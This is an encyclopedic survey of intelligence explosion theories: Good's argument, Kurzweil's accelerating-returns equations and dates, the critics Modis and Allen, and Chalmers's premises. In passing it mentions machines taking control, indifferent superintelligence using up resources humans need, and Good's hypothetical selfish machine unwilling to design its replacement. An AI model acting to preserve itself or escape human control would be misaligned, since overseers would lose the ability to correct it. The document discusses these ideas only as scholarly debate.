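# Intelligence explosion scenarios: Kurzweil's account, the friendliness-focused account and their critics

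## The intelligence explosion and the two accounts of it

An intelligence explosion is a proposed period in which machines improve machines, making their abilities grow at an accelerating rate, far past the human level. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work would also design better machines than humans could, and its successors would do the same. That first machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

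Good wanted such a machine built early. His article opens with the claim that human survival depends on it, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Later writers kept his idea but disagreed about much else. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, treats superhuman intelligence as the next stage of a very long acceleration in technology, and expects people to merge with their machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, starts from Good's loop of machines designing machines and worries about the condition Good set. He asks whether a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field, would have goals that are good for humans. Critics have attacked both accounts, but an argument against one often doesn't affect the other.

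### The word "singularity"

Much of the debate about the intelligence explosion uses the term "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity in finite time. In futurism, it is a break in history caused by accelerating technology or superhuman intelligence. This sense goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation about technology speeding up until it seemed to approach a singularity, beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in its present sense in a 1983 opinion article. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that Vinge's 1993 essay and Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* then popularized it.

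Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) credits von Neumann with the word "singularity" but not fully with the idea, because von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity.

The ideas behind the intelligence explosion are older than the use of the word "singularity" for them. Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, trace them back to the American writer Henry Adams, who proposed in 1904 to measure technological progress by the coal a society burns. In 1909 Adams drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line, which he expected it to reach by about 2025. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and said that people should expect them to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists this remark among the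 forerunners of Good's argument. Eden and colleagues think "singularity" caught on more because of its use for black holes than its use in mathematics. Nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens past its event horizon, and many futurists think the arrival of superintelligence would hide the future in the same way.

### Three schools of thought

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many claims that Yudkowsky (2007), writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted them into three schools. He gave each a core claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

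The accelerating-change school is Kurzweil's. Its core claim is that people intuitively expect roughly as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but there will be more because technology feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Kurzweil's version is his law of accelerating returns, which holds that this feedback makes technological progress grow exponentially or faster.

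Vinge's school is called the event horizon. Human brains have produced all progress so far, and the school's core claim is that technology that improves on those brains will make the future different in kind, beyond just having better gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can foresee such a future at all. A person must play chess at least as well as a chess computer to know where it will move, and would likewise have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do.

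Vinge argued from evolution. Other animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals, and the old models of the world would stop working. Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, computer interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvements to the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought science fiction writers had felt the effect first, because their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

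He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running faster, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever produce human insight. But he did not treat the wall as absolute. He thought reflection on the strong kind could yield reasonable guesses about the world afterwards, and that people could influence how the change began. The chess comparison also doesn't fully support the claim that the future is unpredictable, because a weak player who cannot foresee a master's moves can still foresee losing.

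Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people whose brain-computer interfaces made them smarter would probably use their added intelligence to design better interfaces. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction past its critical point, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to 0.9 others, the series would die out after a total of ten improvements, including the first. If each led to 1.1 others, the series would grow until something outside it, such as a physical limit, stopped it.

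The core claims of the three schools support one another. If technology feeds on itself, machines smarter than humans may come sooner than intuition suggests. Once they exist, they can build still smarter machines, and a world containing their products would be strange in the way Vinge describes. The strong claims, however, conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. Yudkowsky points out that this forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because it requires predicting what a superhuman mind will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because machines thinking at the speed of transistors should make progress faster than the old trend. The explosion and event-horizon claims are in tension too, because predicting that self-improvement will end in superintelligence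 already says something about a future that Vinge considers unpredictable.

Yudkowsky was classifying arguments, so he did not count a bare definition as a school. The Extropians, an early transhumanist movement, had offered one such definition, calling the singularity the moment when technology develops fastest. His scheme is less useful for classifying people, because one person can draw on more than one school. Vinge based his dates largely on the trend in computer hardware, which is accelerating-change reasoning, but quoted Good on the intelligence explosion.

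### Where the two accounts part

Kurzweil does not sharply separate humans from machines. In *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online question session of the International Society for Complexity, Information, and Design (ISCID), he pointed out that some people already have ear or brain implants that replace some biological circuits, and that nobody thinks them less than human. He saw no clear line between those first steps and a fully non-biological equivalent of a brain. He argued that as people merge with technology that increasingly resembles biology, the technology will have the characteristics of a biological human.

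The friendliness-focused account does not assume that Kurzweil's curves will continue, and its advocates have deliberately distanced themselves from them. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, gave no date for the explosion and suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight, not just faster hardware. It worried less about malicious machines than about indifferent ones, which might use up resources that humans need to survive while pursuing their own goals. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both of the institute, write in their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* that they do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that trends are exponential, or even that progress in AI will speed up. They argue that many different paths could lead to an explosion, so showing that Kurzweil's curves level off would not be enough to refute them.

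| | Kurzweil's account | Friendliness-focused account |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the change | A long acceleration across many technologies, computing above all | A feedback loop in which more intelligent minds build still more intelligent ones |
| How predictable it is | Smooth trends allow approximate dates | The direction is foreseeable, the date is not |
| How fast it goes | Along an exponential curve, over decades | Possibly very fast once the loop closes |
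| Who or what becomes superintelligent | People merged with their machines | Machines |
| What decides whether it goes well | Whether human qualities carry over as people and machines merge | Whether the machines' goals are good for humans and stay so |

### Feedback, acceleration and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to make more capable AI, which then helps more. The term does not specify how strong this feedback is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found that some authors apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, which includes almost every technology in history, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

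They work instead with self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth in AI capabilities that keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs are held constant. A company whose AI helps with research, and whose progress quickens while it also buys far more computers every year, shows recursive self-improvement. It shows self-sustaining acceleration only if its progress would keep speeding up without the additional computers. An explosion may not follow from machines that design better machines if each improvement is harder to find than the last, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would.

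"Intelligence explosion" has a loose sense and a strict one. Cunningham and colleagues use the strict one, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers uses the looser one, in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent generation, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He separates this from a "speed explosion", where the machines merely think faster, and his example of the latter, which he takes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, shows how a process could reach infinity by a fixed date. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research. When machines equal to humans take over the research, the first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The waiting times add up to

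2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit inside those four years. Ordinary exponential growth never does this, because a quantity that doubles every two years is still finite on any date one cares to name. Chalmers adds that physics would stop the series somewhere, though probably far above human level. Yudkowsky no longer endorses the article's argument from hardware trends.

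Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It may be fast or slow, with estimates ranging from hours to decades. It may also be local, with one project pulling ahead of everyone else, or global, with the whole economy advancing together. People often conflate whether a takeoff would be local with whether the AI would be friendly. Friendliness is Yudkowsky's term for an AI having goals that are good for humans and keeping them as it improves itself. The economist Robin Hanson conflated the two in 2008, when he wrote of "unfriendly" innovations that let one competitor dominate the rest. In an exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than all others could be perfectly friendly if it did not kill people or order them about, and Hanson reworded the sentence.

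### The debate volumes

Critics and advocates have debated each other in four books, on differing questions. Jay Richards, a philosopher at the Discovery Institute in Seattle, edited the first, *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI* (2002). It grew out of a 1998 discussion of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at George Gilder's Telecosm conference at Lake Tahoe. The discussion's moderator recalls it in Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021), which has the same title as the book. In the book, critics attack Kurzweil's views and he replies, mainly about what a mind is, with speed and feedback as side issues. In an interview for *Kiss me, you human*, Richards described the question as whether mind is "reducible to mechanism or to computation".

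The second exchange began after Chalmers spoke on the singularity at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. At a party, he and Uziel Awret agreed that the talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (Awret 2012). Chalmers's paper was the target article, and it drew enough commentaries to fill two issues in 2012. Awret later combined the issues in a book, *The Singularity* (2016). Chalmers had laid out the case for superintelligence as numbered premises so that sceptics would have to say which one they rejected.

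In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers grouped the 26 articles by their view of a singularity. About four, including Kurzweil's, endorsed it as likely, and about eleven were sympathetic. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical. These add up to 25 because the philosopher Richard Brown's article, on consciousness, is in none of the groups. The contributors had accepted an invitation or sent in a paper, so the counts are weak evidence of expert opinion at large. It is more telling that only three of the seven outright sceptics, by his reckoning, engaged with his arguments in detail.

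*Singularity Hypotheses* carries a 2012 copyright, though Springer published it in April 2013. Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited it. The book has an overview followed by 19 chapters in four parts. These parts cover the case for machine superintelligence, worries about its values, superintelligence through enhanced or emulated humans, and scepticism. Seventeen of the chapters have at least one printed reply, often from the opposing camp. Kurzweil and Vinge reply to the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who argues that growth levels off. Yudkowsky replies to the claim in another chapter that progress is already slowing, and Hanson replies to Muehlhauser and Salamon.

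*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they call "foom". Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked, published the collection in 2013 with a transcript of a live debate from 2011, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. Both men took the prospect of machine intelligence seriously, so most of the book is about how sudden and how local its rise would be.

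Of the four, only *Singularity Hypotheses* set its contributors an explicit scientific standard. Eden and colleagues wrote that any version of the singularity had to be restated as a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture" before scientists could take it up. They sent prospective authors fifteen questions, including what is accelerating, by what measure, and what evidence could refute the claim. The editors found two ideas in every account, acceleration and discontinuity, and their sceptics differ over which one they reject. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti deny the acceleration, while the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson accepts it but sees no reason to think that the next leap will matter more than earlier ones in the history of the universe.

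Kurzweil's account meets the editors' standard more easily because anyone can check a dated curve against what has happened. Good's successors offer no date, so testing their account requires measuring how much one improvement in AI contributes to the next. There was hardly any such contribution to measure in 2012, but by 2026 AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues could attempt an estimate.

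## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and whether growth levels off

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people expect too little change because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He held that the pace of progress was doubling every decade. His best-known estimate, based on this rate, was that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. We get roughly this figure if we count each decade at the pace it reaches by its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the next 40, and all ten together 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. There is no agreed unit for progress in general, so the argument rests mostly on the computing power that a dollar buys, which is easier to measure.

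### S-curves and paradigms

In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve: growth is slow at first, then explosive, and levels off as the technology nears its limits. He calls the underlying method a paradigm. In computing he counts five up to 2001: electromechanical machines like those of the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller without losing the vacuum, and then transistors, which work on a different principle, replaced them. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. Three-dimensional circuits would be the sixth paradigm.

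The S-curves, laid end to end, form a rising envelope. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000. His points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Kurzweil expects a successor each time because he regards technology as an evolutionary process, in which the products of one stage become the tools for the next. Engineers, for example, use current computers to design new ones. Rabbits in a new habitat run out of food and space, but technology draws on its own accumulated order and on human ingenuity in changing markets, and he thinks neither will run short this century. This is a good reason to expect engineers to keep looking for successors, but it doesn't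 guarantee that they will find one in time, and the record he relied on contained only four transitions from one technology to the next.

### The equations

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, turns the feedback into equations. V is the speed of computation that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

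V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is

W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t).

Knowledge and computing speed therefore grow by the same constant percentage every year. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, both double about every two years.

This is ordinary exponential growth, and Kurzweil's data seemed to show something faster. He explained the difference by money. As computing gets better, people spend more on it, so spending N grows exponentially too, and knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times speed:

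N = c₃ e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ e^(c₄t) W

The growth rate is no longer constant and itself rises exponentially. With W₀ as the knowledge at time zero, and exp[x] meaning e to the power x, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)].

Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. Suppose that spending doubles every ten years and that computing speed at first doubles every two. After a decade the doubling time has fallen to one year, and after two decades to six months. (The 2001 essay printed a different solution under the same name, but its exponent grows only with the square of time. The 2005 version is correct.)

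Neither solution reaches infinity at a finite date, so Kurzweil's singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He did consider equations that would produce one, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square, or to any power above one. He rejected them because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge, and because he thought the data matched the double exponential.

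The model's result depends mostly on its assumption about knowledge. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* calls the link between knowledge and speed conservative, since independent innovations usually multiply each other's effects. But the model has no term for discoveries becoming harder to make. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to speed raised to a power below one, the first pair of equations would give growth slower than any exponential.

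Kurzweil then fitted a curve to the machines. With S for calculations per second per $1,000, it is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This gives about one calculation every 28 hours for 1900 and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. Even if the curve describes the machines well, the equations do not explain its shape. The number 3.4 is the factor by which the growth rate rises in a century, and in the equations the growth rate rises exactly as fast as spending on computing. Spending would then have risen only 3.4-fold in a hundred years, but it actually rose from the cost of a few punched-card machines to about a trillion dollars a year.

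### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing capacity to get dates from the curve. In the 2001 essay he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The 2005 appendix uses 10¹⁶, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Simulating the finer behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

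On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys the capacity of one human brain in 2023. One cent buys it in 2037, and by 2049 $1,000 buys the capacity of ten billion brains, which is Kurzweil's round figure for the human race. Errors in the brain estimate have little effect on these dates. If the brain needs 10¹⁹ calculations per second, the first date moves only to about 2031. For the years from 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counts the simpler kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he took to be at least a hundred times cheaper than the conventional kind. This makes the dates about six years earlier.

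Kurzweil calls hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from the brain itself. Scanners would improve exponentially, like other information technology, until researchers could map every region of the brain, model it mathematically and run the model on a computer. An essay reprinted in Kurzweil's *celebrating* (2020), a fifteenth-anniversary collection for the 2005 book, puts brain-level hardware about twenty years away and machine intelligence comparable to a human's within thirty. The year 2029 comes from this kind of judgement, not from the equations. In 1999 he had named it as the date by which a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a broader version of the prediction, that by 2029 an AI will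 be able to do everything any human can.

The later date comes from comparing machines with humanity as a whole. A trillion dollars a year buys a billion computers at $1,000 each. On the fitted curve, each of those computers matches all human brains combined in 2049, so that year's purchases have a billion times the capacity of the human race. For 2045 the factor is about 24 million, or more if spending has grown by then. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* says only that machines will outdo biological brains by a factor of billions some time before 2050. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he thought the imbalance would by then be large enough to call a rupture in human history, not because the curve changes that year.

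### The hardware trend since 2005

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates and writes that the world has "kept on schedule". A dollar, adjusted for inflation, now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months.

This growth is very fast, but slower than his own formula predicts. The formula gives a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, twenty times what he reports, with the doubling time falling to 11 months by 2023. His new graph plots the best machine available at each date from 1939 to 2023 and shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. It does not show the second exponential that had distinguished his law from a generalized Moore's law.

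The loss makes little difference for 2029. If the formula was right about 2005, then $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. At 16 months per doubling, $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2029. Reaching ten billion brains for the same money would take another 33 doublings, or 44 years, which moves that milestone from the formula's date of 2049 to about 2073. In 2045, $1,000 would buy the capacity of some 4,000 brains.

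Kurzweil's description of 2045 has become more modest too. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him predicting that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, while *The Singularity is Nearer* puts the gain in the millions. On the present trend, even a millionfold gain would take far more than $1,000 of hardware per person, unless software also becomes much more efficient.

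### Whether change has been accelerating

Eden and colleagues condense the reasoning of Kurzweil and like-minded writers into an "Argument from Acceleration":

1. Technological progress has long been accelerating.
2. There are good reasons to think that it will go on accelerating for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, its achievements will radically transform human bodies, minds, societies and economies.
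4. So this transformation is likely.

Theodore Modis collected some of the evidence that Kurzweil uses for the first step of his argument, but later rejected the conclusion. In his chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Modis describes a list of 302 milestones in the history of the universe, taken from specialists' timelines and grouped into 28 clusters. They run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, and they get closer together towards the present. Modis assumed that every cluster was equally important, so a cluster brought more change per year if the next one followed sooner.

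An exponential curve and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve both fit the result, and they differ mainly in their predictions. The exponential puts the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with the gaps shrinking so quickly that change becomes infinite in the early 2020s. The S-curve puts them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone and counted this in favour of the S-curve. An updated list would probably include the large language models of the early 2020s, which fall about midway between the two forecasts for the next milestone.

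Modis admits that the data are weak. Only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. He had put the dates into one of them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also wonders whether there has been any acceleration, since people remember recent events better than distant ones and would see milestones cluster near the present in whatever century they made the list. If so, both curves describe human memory. This is a serious objection to the milestone graph, but not to the figures for computing per dollar, because the speed and price of an old machine do not depend on memory.

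### Exponential or logistic

Modis bases his main objection on the logistic curve, the standard mathematical form of an S-curve, which he thinks all natural growth follows:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))).

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and a the steepness. The growth rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Early on, the remaining growth hardly changes, so the curve is almost exponential. The table compares a quantity that keeps doubling with two logistic curves that start out the same way.

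| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 64.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 4,079 |

Someone who can measure to within five per cent will not notice the lower ceiling until about the sixth doubling, when the curve is six per cent of the way to it. The higher ceiling still cannot be detected after twelve doublings. So a good exponential fit cannot rule out a ceiling or show where one is.

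Modis estimates the ceiling with a rule of thumb that nothing can have a serious impact until it reaches about a tenth of its final size. In his examples of US oil production, Moore's law and world population, the exponential became dramatic at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling. He concludes that anything that already matters to society can grow by another factor of 14 at most. He allowed Moore's law three more generations from 2012, less than an eightfold gain. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every 16 months, computing power per dollar rose about 300-fold between 2012 and 2023. Modis was counting transistors on a chip, which is a different measure, but he meant the 14-fold limit to hold for any quantity that might contribute to a singularity, and computing power per dollar exceeded it.

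Kurzweil replied in print that Modis attacks a claim he never made, because his law covers the price-performance and capacity of information technologies. Modis had also shown S-curves or stable levels for US GDP, deaths from AIDS and car accidents, and nuclear power, none of which is an information technology. Kurzweil adds that counts of Internet users or of transistors on a chip are not basic measures either. He is right about the car accidents. GDP is harder to dismiss, because the 2005 equations rely on rising expenditure on computing to make progress doubly exponential, and the appendix links that expenditure to an exponentially growing economy. Modis expected US growth to slow progressively from 2013, which would also slow the growth of that expenditure.

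Modis also argues that a succession of paradigms does not prevent growth from levelling off, because small S-curves add up to a larger one that levels off too. Kurzweil calls this irrelevant, yet he accepts that there is an ultimate ceiling, set by the matter and energy needed to compute, store or transmit a bit. He puts it trillions of times above the present level. They therefore disagree about the height of the ceiling. Settling this requires physics and engineering, since the data so far fit either view.

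Vinge replies in the same volume that the important questions are how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. If it does, growth could level off afterwards without preventing superhuman intelligence. Modis's own numbers illustrate this. He thought Kurzweil's ultimate forecast of 10⁵⁰ calculations per second would prove too high by at least 25 orders of magnitude, mostly because nobody would want so much computing power. Reducing the forecast by exactly 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10²⁵ calculations per second, a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

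### Whether intelligence gets harder to build

Computing power leads to a transformation only if someone can write the software. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, cognitive scientists in Messina, think that human-like machines are possible but that research on them tends to slow down, because each success reveals more abilities that intelligence depends on. In their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* they measure the distance still to go as a sum over all the component processes known so far:

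D = Σ (1 − bₚ),

where bₚ is a machine's performance on process p, from 0 for hopeless to 1 for fully intelligent. Research moves each bₚ towards 1 and so reduces D. But after some years of study, a fraction of the processes give rise to new ones that researchers have barely begun to work on, and D goes up again. In their examples, with new processes appearing every five or eight years, D eventually grows without limit. In a milder version, where later discoveries matter less and become rarer, it stays around 1 for a century.

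Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that D counts only the processes that researchers know about, so it can rise while machines get better. Their best evidence is the history of artificial vision. In 1959 neuroscientists found cells in the visual cortex that respond to particular orientations, which looked like a first step towards machines that see as people do. But the computation in that area turned out to be only a small part of vision, and the simplest. They also thought that no model of language had matched a small neural network from 1990, and that no artificial system could design an algorithm. Neither is true now. Kurzweil points out that language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini turn ordinary language into computer code, and by 2026 AI systems devise new algorithms. Plebe and Perconti's hypothesis had treated each process as a research field with its own slow progress, but training one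 large network on large amounts of text improved many abilities at once.

In his printed reply, Yudkowsky draws on evolution. Natural selection took much longer to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, than from *Australopithecus* to modern people. If each gain in intelligence were harder to achieve than the last, the later stage should have taken longer. He was not defending Kurzweil, since in the same reply he calls exponential theories of progress probably wrong and says that Moore's law had already broken down. His evidence does not fully answer Plebe and Perconti's claim about research, because evolution builds intelligence by trial and error, while they had in mind scientists trying to understand it. But evolution does show that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding its parts.

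In "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves treated scientific understanding as the central issue. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Scientists are unlikely to reach that understanding by 2045, because their work would have to speed up massively. Allen and Greaves instead expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they explain that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They did not rule out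 a singularity, and *Existential risk from AI* quotes their view that it would be "a very long time coming".

Kurzweil had dealt with this kind of criticism before, and says he wrote the 2005 book partly to answer it. He holds that knowledge of the brain grows exponentially, like other information. The essay reprinted in *celebrating* cites mathematical models of several dozen brain regions, and implants that take over the work of cells destroyed by Parkinson's disease. On software, his reply to Modis cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to that gain, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The example shows that software can improve faster than hardware, but a single, well-defined optimization problem is a poor guide to how quickly people learn to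 build general intelligence.

Cannon (2011) instead argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand, so a simulated brain might work even if nobody could explain it.

The progress of the following years came from deep learning, in which engineers train large artificial neural networks on data, rather than from either of these routes through the brain. Kurzweil's 2001 essay lists such training among the possible routes and predicts that computers would read and understand documents by the 2010s, but it calls copying the brain the most compelling scenario. Deep learning also fits Allen and Greaves's scheme, under building an equivalent from scratch. Kurzweil now describes deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. The engineers did not need the detailed map of the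 brain that he had expected to supply the software, so the complexity brake on neuroscience did not hold them back.

### Acceleration on a cosmic scale

Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration in *Singularity Hypotheses*, where he measures complexity by the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. The rate is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 2 for a human body and 300 for modern technological society. The highest values have risen faster and faster over the history of the universe, and Chaisson treats a coming technological singularity as one more step in that rise, perhaps part of a change that began with agriculture.

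Modis calls this the best attempt to quantify complexity that he has seen, but objects that it would make a jet engine a thousand times more complex than a mammal. He also notes that the successive growth curves in Chaisson's data get shorter, and takes this as a sign that the overall curve is approaching its ceiling, whereas Kurzweil takes the shortening of paradigms as a sign of acceleration. Chaisson does not extend his curve into the future. His argument is about significance on a cosmic scale, and it leaves open how much the next stage would change human life.

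## Good's argument that self-improving machines lead to an explosion

Good's argument concerns what a machine could do once somebody had built it, so it does not depend on Kurzweil's curves. In numbered steps, Good's 1965 version runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
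3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

Good's definition implies that such a machine could design machines better than humans can. He supports the further claim that an explosion would follow only with the word "unquestionably". Humans built the first machine, and it designs better than they do, so it should be able to build something better than itself. Its successor would be a better designer still. Each machine in the series would improve on the last, but the total improvement may be small. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly and that the machines actually build their successors.

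In a research report for IBM, Good (1959) was already confident that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He expected the transition to be very short, because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a critical size. He thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

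In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) made a milder claim, again using the word "unquestionably", that science would develop far faster than any science had before. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. The same essay contains several objections that later critics took up. A brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize, just as companies and countries can grow too large. There might be a ceiling to machine intelligence, although Good thought it "odds on" that there was none. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming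 larger.

### Chalmers's three premises

In his 2010 reconstruction of the argument, Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
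2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step holds only if no defeater, such as a war or a ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

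Chalmers gives two main arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can think ahead should be able to produce it much faster. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

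Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Deep learning is extendible in this way, which makes the extension premise more plausible now than it was in 2010.

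The amplification premise contains the step that Good called unquestionable. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any human, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series creates a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, the series eventually reaches superintelligence. This requires the ability to design intelligent systems to rise at least in proportion to any increase in intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

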